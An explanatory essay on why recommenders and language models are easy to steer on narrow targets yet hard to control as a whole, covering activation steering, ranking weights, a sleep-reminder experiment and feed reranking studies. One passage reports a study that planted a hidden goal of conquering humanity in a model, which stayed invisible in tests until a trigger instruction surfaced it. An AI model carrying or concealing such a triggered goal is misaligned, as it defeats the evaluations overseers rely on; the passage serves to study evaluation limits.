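# Why learned systems are easy to steer on one target and hard to control as a whole

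## What counts as a narrow target and as aggregate behavior

A learned system is a computer system whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Recommenders, which choose and order the items each user of a platform sees, are learned systems, as are the language models behind chatbots. Operators can control specific outputs of these systems more easily than their overall effects. For example, the operator of a video platform can put a chosen video in a million users' feeds the same day by adding a constant to the score that determines its rank, but cannot predict how the platform will change those users' habits over the next few months.

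In a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform boosted the ranking of those clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group. The narrow target was exposure to the clips, and 18.5% of the boosted group received at least one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The aggregate behavior was late-night use, which rose by 14.75% in the boosted group during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks later.

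The boost is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to steer a system. An intervention's *target behavior* is the one measurable behavior that the operator means to change with it. For the boost, that was how often the clips appeared. The campaign's designers hoped the boost would also reduce night use, but night use was not the target. A change in any behavior other than the target is a *side effect*.

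### How the systems produce their behavior

On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, the recommender first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it. The prediction uses features of the video, circumstances such as the time of day, and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that summarizes the user's tastes based on past behavior. A weighted combination of the predictions gives the *ranking score*, with weights that the platform chooses to suit its business, and the ten or twenty highest-scoring videos go to the user's phone. TikTok describes a similar sequence for its own feed, with some fixed rules and a check that replaces videos too similar to their neighbors. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists similar predictions, such as how long a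 user will look at a post. Users' responses become new training data, which makes the system a *closed loop*, meaning that its outputs affect its later inputs.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers. Each layer recalculates the lists using its *weights*, which are numbers set during training. The intermediate results are the model's *activations*. The model uses the activations at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model uses the same weights whether it produces a recipe or a refusal. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to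 the activations partway up the stack while the model runs, without changing the weights.

A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights further by training on a smaller, chosen set. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, used sets of a thousand question-and-answer pairs, such as one in which the model always names the owl as its favorite animal. Narrow targets like this can be easy to hit. When they trained a model on six alternative preferences and manners, including a liking for cats and an interest in chemistry, each appeared in 100% of the test responses.

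*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses grades in place of example answers. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps: pre-train a language model, train a separate reward model on human judgments, then optimize the language model for the reward model's score. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The paper describes this as a control loop, with the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. The signal carries little information, however, because in the basic version each answer gets a single number that doesn't show which feature of the answer earned it.

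### Three meanings of aggregate behavior

*Aggregate behavior* is what a system does across all its behaviors, all its inputs and its whole period of use. This definition combines three different things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

Aggregate behavior includes how a model scores on behaviors other than the target, even on the same inputs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three language models toward about fifty behaviors each, such as taking initiative or being thorough. They kept the prompts fixed and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. Most were modest, and the median significant effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25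 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Vectors in random directions moved it by only about 0.007, so the effects aren't noise. They appeared on ordinary requests without a long wait, but finding them required scoring more than the target behavior.

A second meaning of aggregate behavior is behavior on every input, including the rare ones. Hahm and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictitious character, Quanquer, who loves quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Afterwards the model expressed no wish to conquer anyone in 100 test responses. Then they gave it a standing instruction to show an interest in quantum mechanics, with no mention of conquest, and it expressed the goal of conquest in 47% of responses on average. The same instructions produced 0% in a model that had not seen the documents. The researchers planted this behavior, so the 47% does not estimate how common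 hidden behavior is in ordinary models. But the result shows that a score of 0% on one set of questions can reveal little about the next set. Even for questions of the same kind, zero out of 100 does not rule out a low rate. If the true rate were 3%, a tester drawing 100 independent responses would still see none about one time in twenty.

The third meaning is the long run, after users have changed their habits and the system has retrained on what they did. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities at a day-long workshop. Platforms care most about outcomes that they track by the quarter or the year, but their experiments typically last between three days and three months, so they have to extrapolate. The experts thought this works better than an outsider might fear, because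 an effect that is positive in the short run is usually positive in the long run too. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

The size of an early effect is less dependable than its sign. A badging feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. The sign can also reverse, especially when the change concerns the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, that group was more active after one month but less active after two years. A two-month test might well have missed this reversal. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence on such trajectories is scarce. The sleep campaign's effect on night use shrank over eight weeks but stayed positive throughout, so it was not a reversal.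 The campaign's designers had predicted the wrong sign for the first night.

An intervention can preserve aggregate behavior in one of these senses but not in another. A steering vector that left the 66 other behaviors unchanged on every prompt in a test set could still have unintended effects on a prompt outside it. A ranking change might look harmless on every measure for two weeks and then alter what the recommender learns.

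### Moving an average and guaranteeing a set

Part of the asymmetry is a matter of logic, before any facts about neural networks or feeds come in. To steer a system, an operator needs one intervention that shifts one average:

$$\text{there is a } u \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}_x[B(x,u)] - \mathbb{E}_x[B(x,0)] > d$$

Here $u$ is the intervention, $0$ stands for leaving the system alone, $x$ is an input, $B$ measures how strongly the target behavior appears, $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs, and $d$ is the shift the operator wants. A *guarantee* has another form. It is a justified statement that a property $P$ holds over a stated set of inputs $S$, with any error probability given. Without an error allowance it reads:

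$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } S,\ P(x) \text{ holds}$$

An intervention meant to make replies more concise on average has succeeded if it raises the share of concise replies from 50% to 80%, even though one reply in five still rambles. But a single rambling reply would break a guarantee that every reply will be concise. A guarantee is also harder to check, because a few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average fairly well, while no sample covers every prompt that somebody might type.

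The operator who steers also chooses $u$ and can discard attempts that fail. Ong and colleagues report doing this: of 67 candidate behaviors, only 52, 52 and 47 in their three models had a steering vector that reliably moved its own target, and they used only those vectors as interventions. Narrow steering therefore doesn't always work, but the operator only needs it to work on some target.

Whether a target is narrow or aggregate is also separate from whether it is met on average or guaranteed. TikTok, for example, makes videos from accounts of people under 16 ineligible for its main feed. This is close to a guarantee because it covers every user's feed, but it concerns one narrow matter. It is attainable, as long as the recorded ages are right, because a fixed rule excludes those videos regardless of their predicted scores. No such rule enforces a promise that the feed will never harm a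 teenager's sleep.

"Change X" is a weaker demand than "change X and nothing else", because an intervention that changes X with even one side effect meets only the first. With 67 behaviors on the list, the stronger demand adds 66 conditions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative violated 36 of them, and steering toward the detection of harmful intent violated 9. In a ranked feed, nobody can strictly meet the stronger demand, because slots are limited and a video that moves up pushes another one out. Some side effects are hardly faults, since a more concise answer tends to explain less. In practice, "nothing else" has to mean that no other behavior on some list changes by more than some tolerance. No list of behaviors is complete, and the smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could detect was about 0.1 points.

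### Three readings of the asymmetry

One explanation for why the whole is so much harder to control than the part is structural. An operator has a few inputs, while the system has a great many behaviors. These behaviors share weights or compete for the same slots, and users react to what they see, which changes the next round of training. Control theory has exact conditions for when a few inputs can set many outputs, and on this view learned systems in use mostly fail to meet them. Better tools would then move or shrink the side effects without giving the operator control of the whole.

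Another possible explanation for the gap is that the tools are immature. Activation steering is a young technique, and until recently its users checked for side effects afterwards, on a handful of measures. Before doing any steering, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged. Measurement is also immature, since few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn which early signs predict late outcomes. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow as these methods improve.

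Operators may instead lack the incentive to control the whole system. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon offered three possible reasons why recommenders did not already serve their users' values: there is little money in it, it is very difficult, or the solution is a public good in which companies underinvest. They favored a mixture of the last two, so they partly share the view that the tools are lacking. They later conceded that their essay's evidence of concrete harm was weak, and a commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender objected that nobody could tell whether alignment was improving without a way to measure it.

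Regulators in Brussels have lately argued most strongly for the incentive reading. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a press release of 6 February, the European Commission said its preliminary view was that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll could harm its users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time that minors spend on the app at night. TikTok called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. On 6 November, the Commission announced a second finding, also preliminary, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concerned "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. An official told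 journalists that the case was "addressing a business model", according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

The incentive explanation has to specify which outcomes operators neglect. The platforms at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe have strong commercial reasons to know whether a change will keep users for years, but they still cannot measure this in a typical experiment. They have less incentive to find out how a change affects users' sleep.

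## Boosting and demoting content in a recommender

The operator of a recommender usually steers it through the ranking score, which on most large platforms is a weighted sum of predictions. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give a formula from leaked TikTok documents. It takes the probabilities that the user will play, like and comment on a video, plus the expected playing time, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. A boost is one more term in the sum. For user $u$ and item $i$, the score becomes

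$$s(u,i)=\sum_j w_j\,\hat{y}_j(u,i)+b(u,i)$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the prediction for action $j$ (such as a like), $w_j$ is the weight on that action, and $b$ is the boost, which is zero for nearly every item. A trained model produces the predictions. Employees choose the weights, and according to Milli and colleagues they rely on experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. They can change a weight or a boost without retraining the model.

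Suppose that a feed has room for three videos, and that the weights are 1 for a like, 4 for a share and 0.05 for each second watched. For one user, the model makes these invented predictions about four candidates:

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 20 | 1.18 |
| B | 20% | 1% | 14 | 0.94 |
| C | 5% | 3% | 12 | 0.77 |
| D | 8% | 1% | 10 | 0.62 |

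The user gets A, B and C. If the operator adds a boost of 0.2 to D, its score rises to 0.82 and it takes third place from C. A boost of 0.1 would leave D at 0.72 and the feed unchanged. For another user, whose third-best video scores 1.0, a boost of 0.2 isn't enough. So a fixed boost puts D in some feeds and not in others, unless it is large enough to lift D above every other video. The video that drops out also differs from feed to feed, and the operator doesn't choose it.

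Changing a weight has wider effects. If the operator raises the weight on shares from 4 to 20, C's score becomes 1.25 and B's becomes 1.10, so they swap places, although the operator may not have been thinking of either video. The same change can also reorder every other feed on the platform.

### Boosts, filters and weights

Platforms boost items for many reasons, including deals with influencers and brands, as Luo and colleagues note. They cite a 2023 *Forbes* article by Baker-White about a "heating" button at TikTok that could make anyone go viral. An operator can also boost a whole class of posts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X, formerly Twitter, changed its code in July 2026 to favor posts from mutual followers (users who follow each other). Hutchinson thought it odd that a feed needed this change.

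A boost reliably raises the chance that users will see the item, though the increase can be modest. The platform that ran the sleep reminder campaign never told the researchers how large its boost was, but their figures give a rough idea. About a third of the users in the sample never opened the app during the boosted hours. Among the rest, about 27% of the boosted group received a reminder clip.

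Demotion subtracts from an item's score or cuts it by some fraction, while a filter removes the item whatever its score. X published its filtering code in August 2026 (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*), and *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) described how users could now check their own posts for restrictions. Filters are the most dependable tool an operator has, but they move the uncertainty to the decision about which posts to remove, which another learned system often makes on a large platform.

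A milder kind of demotion removes one term from the ranking sum. Peter Mick, an X user who uses the language model Claude to help read each release of X's code, described an example from early December 2026 in a thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X's spam check, which uses its Grok model, labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and the ranking then leaves out their predicted replies. Such a post can still rank high if the model predicts that people will like it. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is already in force. The same release contains a 70% cut, which X has not turned on, for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes.

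Weights are the broadest of these tools, and Facebook's are the best-known example of weight changes having unintended consequences. When the company introduced emoji reactions, it weighted each one five times as heavily as an ordinary thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues recount that Facebook's staff later found that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. In 2018 Facebook changed its weights again to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the new weights were making divisive content go viral and so encouraging people to produce it. According to leaked documents, political parties in Europe complained that the change had forced them to be more negative and pushed them toward more extreme positions. Publishers and parties have a stake in their own reach, so their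 complaints are weaker evidence than the staff's finding about the angry reaction. But they suggest the same problem, which is that Facebook had much less control over what people would post to get reactions than over how much each reaction counted.

X's published weights show how precisely an operator can set these exchange rates and how often it changes them. In the version Twitter released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75, according to CSMaP, a research center at New York University. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that predicted negative feedback also had a high weight, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since its release. On August 13, 2026, X published the weights it uses in production, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying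 a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. By early December the ratio had fallen to about 28, based on the weights Mick lists, which give 20 points to a copied link and 0.708 to a like.

The weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August. X has changed it four times since then, and it is now −55.72. The weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a user will tap "not interested" on a post, not by the number of actual taps. Each percentage point increase in that probability lowers the post's score by about 0.56 points. To offset this, the predicted probability of a like would have to rise by 79 percentage points.

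X knows that exchange rate because it sets the rate itself. It is harder to know which posts will gain from a new rate, because that depends on the predictions. According to X's description of a May 2026 release, these come from a Grok-based transformer, a type of neural network. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* raises a related doubt about how much outsiders can learn from part of the code while Grok's role in the ranking remains unclear.

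### How producers respond to the weights

Once producers know or guess the weights, they can aim for the actions that count most. Milli and colleagues model this as a contest between two producers for the top place in one user's feed. Each producer can put effort into raising the predicted probability of an action without improving the item, for example by writing a clickbait title to get clicks. Effort has a cost that grows with its square, and some actions are harder to manipulate than others. The model has a single equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither producer gains by departing. In it, both producers put the same effort into action $j$:

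$$e_j^*=c\,\frac{w_j}{a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ measures how hard the action is to manipulate, and $c$ is a factor that is larger when the contest is close. Because $c$ is the same for every action, the ratio of effort between two actions is proportional to the ratio of their weights. If angry reactions and thumbs-ups were equally easy to provoke, giving angry reactions five times the weight would draw five times the effort.

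The model also implies that users are no worse off. Both producers make the same effort, so their efforts cancel out, and the better item is as likely to rank first as if neither had tried. Only the producers lose, because they put in effort that gains them nothing. But the model assumes that each item's value to the user is fixed, so it leaves out the European parties' complaint that the weights had changed the content itself. It is more convincing as an account of where producers direct their effort than as evidence that users come to no harm.

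X's label for posts that fish for replies looks like an operator's answer to this problem. X gives 20 points for a predicted reply between mutual followers, which gives producers a reason to fish for replies, and the label takes those points away from posts that fish too openly. Each such fix also has a narrow target, and producers can respond to it too.

Better weights can also have good side effects. Leaving aside manipulation, Milli and colleagues prove that the best weight for the user on each action is proportional to how well the action distinguishes valuable items from less valuable ones, divided by the variance of its prediction. A like may be a better sign of value than a click, for instance, but if likes are rare, the model predicts them less accurately, so their weight should be reduced. When the researchers applied this rule to past data on about 70 million web links shared on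 Facebook, the resulting weights reduced misinformation and favored links to higher-quality sites, although the researchers had targeted neither outcome. Because the data was from the past, however, producers had no chance to adapt to the new weights.

### Controls in the hands of users

Users have narrow tools of their own, such as buttons for rejecting a video or a channel, but the largest audit of these tools suggests that suppressing one kind of content is not always easy. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data on how they used YouTube's controls. Mozilla concluded that the controls influenced recommendations but that the effect was "meager", and that most unwanted videos still got through. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button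 12% and "not interested" 11%.

The channel button probably works best because it applies to a definite set of videos, while with "not interested" the system has to infer what the user disliked. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites an earlier study that also found the channel button the most effective at steering suggestions away from unwanted videos. Another study it cites found that such buttons were useful only after an unwanted recommendation had appeared.

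Results from TikTok are more favorable. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on the mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could make accounts with the same past behave differently. They first trained one account's feed toward cooking by watching cooking videos. Some of its copies kept watching them, others skipped them, and others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history, so the button evidently outweighed the watching that came before it.

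The button did not always have this advantage. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and skipping worked about as well in five of the 15 runs. The effect also did not always last. In a further phase of 200 videos, some accounts stopped signaling disinterest and watched every video on the topic that came up. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped, and in five of 15 for those that had used the button. Because these relapses followed renewed watching, they don't show that a rejection wears off by itself, and a recommender that never responded to a change of mind would also be flawed. The results also don't show whether watching a single betting video in a weak moment would bring the topic back for someone trying to give them up.

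It is unclear how far these results apply to real users. The accounts were more persistent than most people, followed one topic at a time, and were set up to use a button that TikTok puts behind the share menu or a long press. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the situation had changed significantly when its researchers reran earlier audits after three years. A strong effect in one year's experiment may therefore not appear in the next. The paper also reports that small differences in how a simulated user behaves can change the outcome. Data that its researchers obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok may not take explicit actions into account in some audit set-ups.

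Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives a theoretical reason why skipping is such a weak tool. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays, and the algorithm maximizes the time she spends. Suppose that tempting videos hold her for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four, and that she always opens the useful ones. Favoring useful videos then gains the algorithm more time only if she opens tempting ones less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. Each time she refuses a tempting video, she gives up a little enjoyment now for a better feed later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A user who is too short-sighted ends up conforming to the algorithm's goal. Shirali shows that adding even a small signal that takes some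 effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. This fits the TikTok result, in which the button usually did more than skipping.

### The sleep reminder experiment

Outside audits can follow a few dozen accounts, or volunteers who may not be typical. The sleep reminder campaign gave Luo and colleagues a stronger test of a boost's effects because the platform itself randomized which users got the boost. The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022, with a tenth of all registered users in the boosted group. The researchers followed only users who were active on the first day, and the boosted and control groups closely matched in gender, city type, phone price and app use in the previous week.

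Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system boosted the reminder clips only until one appeared in a user's feed. Each user therefore received at most one boosted clip, generally under 30 seconds long, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

Besides the 14.75% rise in late-night use, the boosted group used the app 2.18% more overall than the control group during the campaign. Two checks suggest that the boost was the cause. Live-streams, which were not boosted, gained no viewing time, and among people who never opened the app in the small hours, the two groups used it equally.

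These averages include everyone the platform assigned to the boost, whether or not a clip reached them. For those who saw a clip because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that total use rose by 13.5% and night use by 93%. The 93% figure is probably too high because it compares the increase with average night use in the whole sample, including the third who had none. The people the clips reached were by definition awake and using the app, so their night use would have been above average anyway, and the same increase is a smaller proportion of it.

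Night use remained higher after the boost ended. It was 13.8% above the control group's in the campaign week, 6.9% above it in the following week and 3.6% above it in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, although the statistical evidence for those small differences is much weaker, and after that there was no detectable effect. Users with no night use in the week before the experiment may have responded as the campaign's designers had hoped. Among them, the boosted group spent about 2% less time on the app at night than the controls, but the difference is only marginally significant.

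Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise to what the recommender learned. They argue that before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it showed them little of it and got little data that could correct the estimate. The boost showed these users celebrity videos, and their responses gave the system information it would not otherwise have collected. The researchers call this forced exploration.

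A further part of the account explains why ordinary use had not corrected the error already. Updating a recommendation policy has costs, such as retraining and engineering work, so in the model the platform updates only when the expected gain is large enough. Let $m_0$ be the system's current estimate of a user's taste for celebrity content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ the true taste. New data move the estimate part of the way toward the truth:

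$$m=(1-\omega)\,m_0+\omega\,\theta$$

The fraction $\omega$ is larger when the data are more informative. The policy changes only if $m$ differs from $m_0$ by more than a threshold $\Delta$. Smaller differences fall in what the researchers call the *inaction zone*, where the platform keeps the old policy even though its estimate is wrong.

Suppose a user's true taste for celebrity content is 0.6, the system estimates it at 0.3, and the estimate must move by more than 0.1 to trigger a policy update. Routine data with an $\omega$ of 0.2 would move the estimate by 0.06, too little for an update. Campaign data with an $\omega$ of 0.5 would move it by 0.15, so the system would update its policy to 0.45 and keep showing this user more celebrity content after the boost ended. The user would then watch more because the feed would match their taste better than before. On this account, a message about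 sleep increased night use because the recommender used the response to it as evidence about entertainment.

### Did the recommender learn, or did users just like the clips?

The randomization establishes that the campaign raised night use, but not why. One explanation is that users liked the celebrity clips and the recommender changed as a result. A simpler explanation is that the recommender didn't change, and users stayed on the app at 2 a.m. because they enjoyed the clips.

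If the only change was that people enjoyed a clip, the effect should have faded quickly after the campaign. About half of it disappeared within a week, but the other half declined slowly over the next seven weeks. One clip of under 30 seconds would not keep people up late for that many weeks, so something else must have sustained the effect. It could have been the recommender, but people who stay up late for a week may also get used to it.

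The composition of the feeds is better evidence of learning. Luo and colleagues compared the share of recommendations that went to each of 38 categories. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's share was 3.9% larger than the control group's for games and 2.5% larger for anime, but 2.4% smaller for books and 1.8% smaller for cars. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most, a strong relationship (p < 0.001). A habit of staying up late would not obviously produce this pattern.

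Two facts fit the account less well. Celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly undersupplied, gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, and the boosted group spent more of its app time at night. If night feeds generally contain more games and anime and fewer books, the group's overall shares would shift even if the system had learned nothing new about its users. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

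The researchers also tested whether the clips had worked like advertisements for celebrity content. They split the number of videos that users played into two factors, the number that the system recommended and the proportion of those that users chose to watch. Advertising should raise that proportion most for celebrity videos and related categories. Instead, it rose in almost every category, and the rise was not significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrities (p = 0.23). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. They say they can't fully exclude the possibility that the clips made users fonder of the platform in general. However, such users might also have been expected to watch more live-streams, and they did not.

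The subgroup evidence adds little. If the system had learned something new, it should have learned the most about users whose taste for celebrities was still uncertain. The researchers couldn't observe that uncertainty, so they divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them in the week before the campaign. The share of celebrity videos barely moved in the group with the most exposure, rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third groups, and rose by 0.6% in the two groups with the least. The learning account predicts this order, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. When the researchers counted only the top 20 videos of each day, the rises in the second and third groups were half as large, and the two groups with the least exposure showed slight declines.

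## From changed feeds to changed attitudes

Operators can control what people see fairly well by changing a feed's ranking. Researchers have also studied whether such changes affect what people think, mostly in the context of US party politics. They usually measure *affective polarization*, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Participants rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and a smaller gap between the two ratings means less polarization. Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees.

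### The Facebook experiments of 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta and a group of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One tested the common idea that feeds polarize people by showing them mostly their own side. For three months, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, as strongly as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 23,377 users. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

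The demotion had side effects on the feed. Treated users saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. Posts from the other political side filled only a little of the freed space, and posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of it. Treated users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset some of the change.

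Other experiments in the series gave users a chronological feed, reduced the number of reshared posts or removed political ads. These changes didn't detectably affect polarization either.

The null result from Nyhan and colleagues rules out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. In a later sample of American social media users, the thermometer gap had a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so 0.12 standard deviations is about 4 degrees. An effect of one or two degrees could therefore have gone unnoticed. Political posts also made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so much of the demotion fell on posts that had nothing to do with politics.

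### Targeting hostile posts

Language models have since made it possible to sort posts by their content as well as their source. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the server moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added them to others' feeds for a week.

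Before the change, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of the feed. The demotion cut exposure to them by 91% relative to a control group, and those participants ended the study 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party. In a parallel experiment with its own control group, the added posts raised exposure by 23%, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder. The journal version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also gives a shift of about two points.

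Removing nine or ten hostile posts in every hundred changed attitudes about as much as adding two or three, so the effect doesn't seem to be proportional to the number of posts. Chance could explain part of this, because both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the demotion and is even wider for the added posts. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed from the ones X would have shown.

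The effects on mood were briefer. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness almost 4 points lower. Neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers last measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long that change lasted.

### Five rankings on three platforms

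In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same method for much longer, with more people and more kinds of ranking. They chose three rankings through a peer-reviewed contest and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rankings, or none, to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people.

Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. One moved up those a classifier rated compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the other also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Add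 News inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined the thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone shrank by about 1.5 degrees, but this was significant only at the 10% level. General trust in other people rose slightly. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms when asked questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world.

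The rankings differ widely in ways the averages don't show. In the table below, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations and time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
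| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Add News was designed to help people know more about the news, while the other four rankings were meant to reduce polarization. Participants who got the extra news did no better at telling true headlines from false ones, but their polarization fell as much as anyone's. The ranking's clearest benefit was therefore a side effect. This wasn't a complete surprise, because an earlier experiment had found a similar drop in polarization when people subscribed to news from the other side.

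The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the decline in user experience. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. Posts that contradict people's preconceptions can also be unpleasant to read.

Stray and colleagues report that time use changed overall by −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These figures should average all five rankings, but they match those for the two reordering rankings alone to within about 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the table's five rows gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. The separate rows are therefore a safer guide. In them, Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about as much as the best-performing ranking raised it.

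### A large change in the feed and a small change in people

The changes to the feeds were substantial. The two reordering rankings moved posts an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50 on X. Challenging Stereotypes replaced about 20% of the posts, and the posts added by Add News could make up as much as 15% of the feed.

The change in attitudes was tiny by comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen treated participant will be less polarized than a randomly chosen control participant about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average gap went from about 40 degrees to about 39. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the shift would undo about two and a half years of growth. That is correct, but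 it partly reflects how slowly the gap grows.

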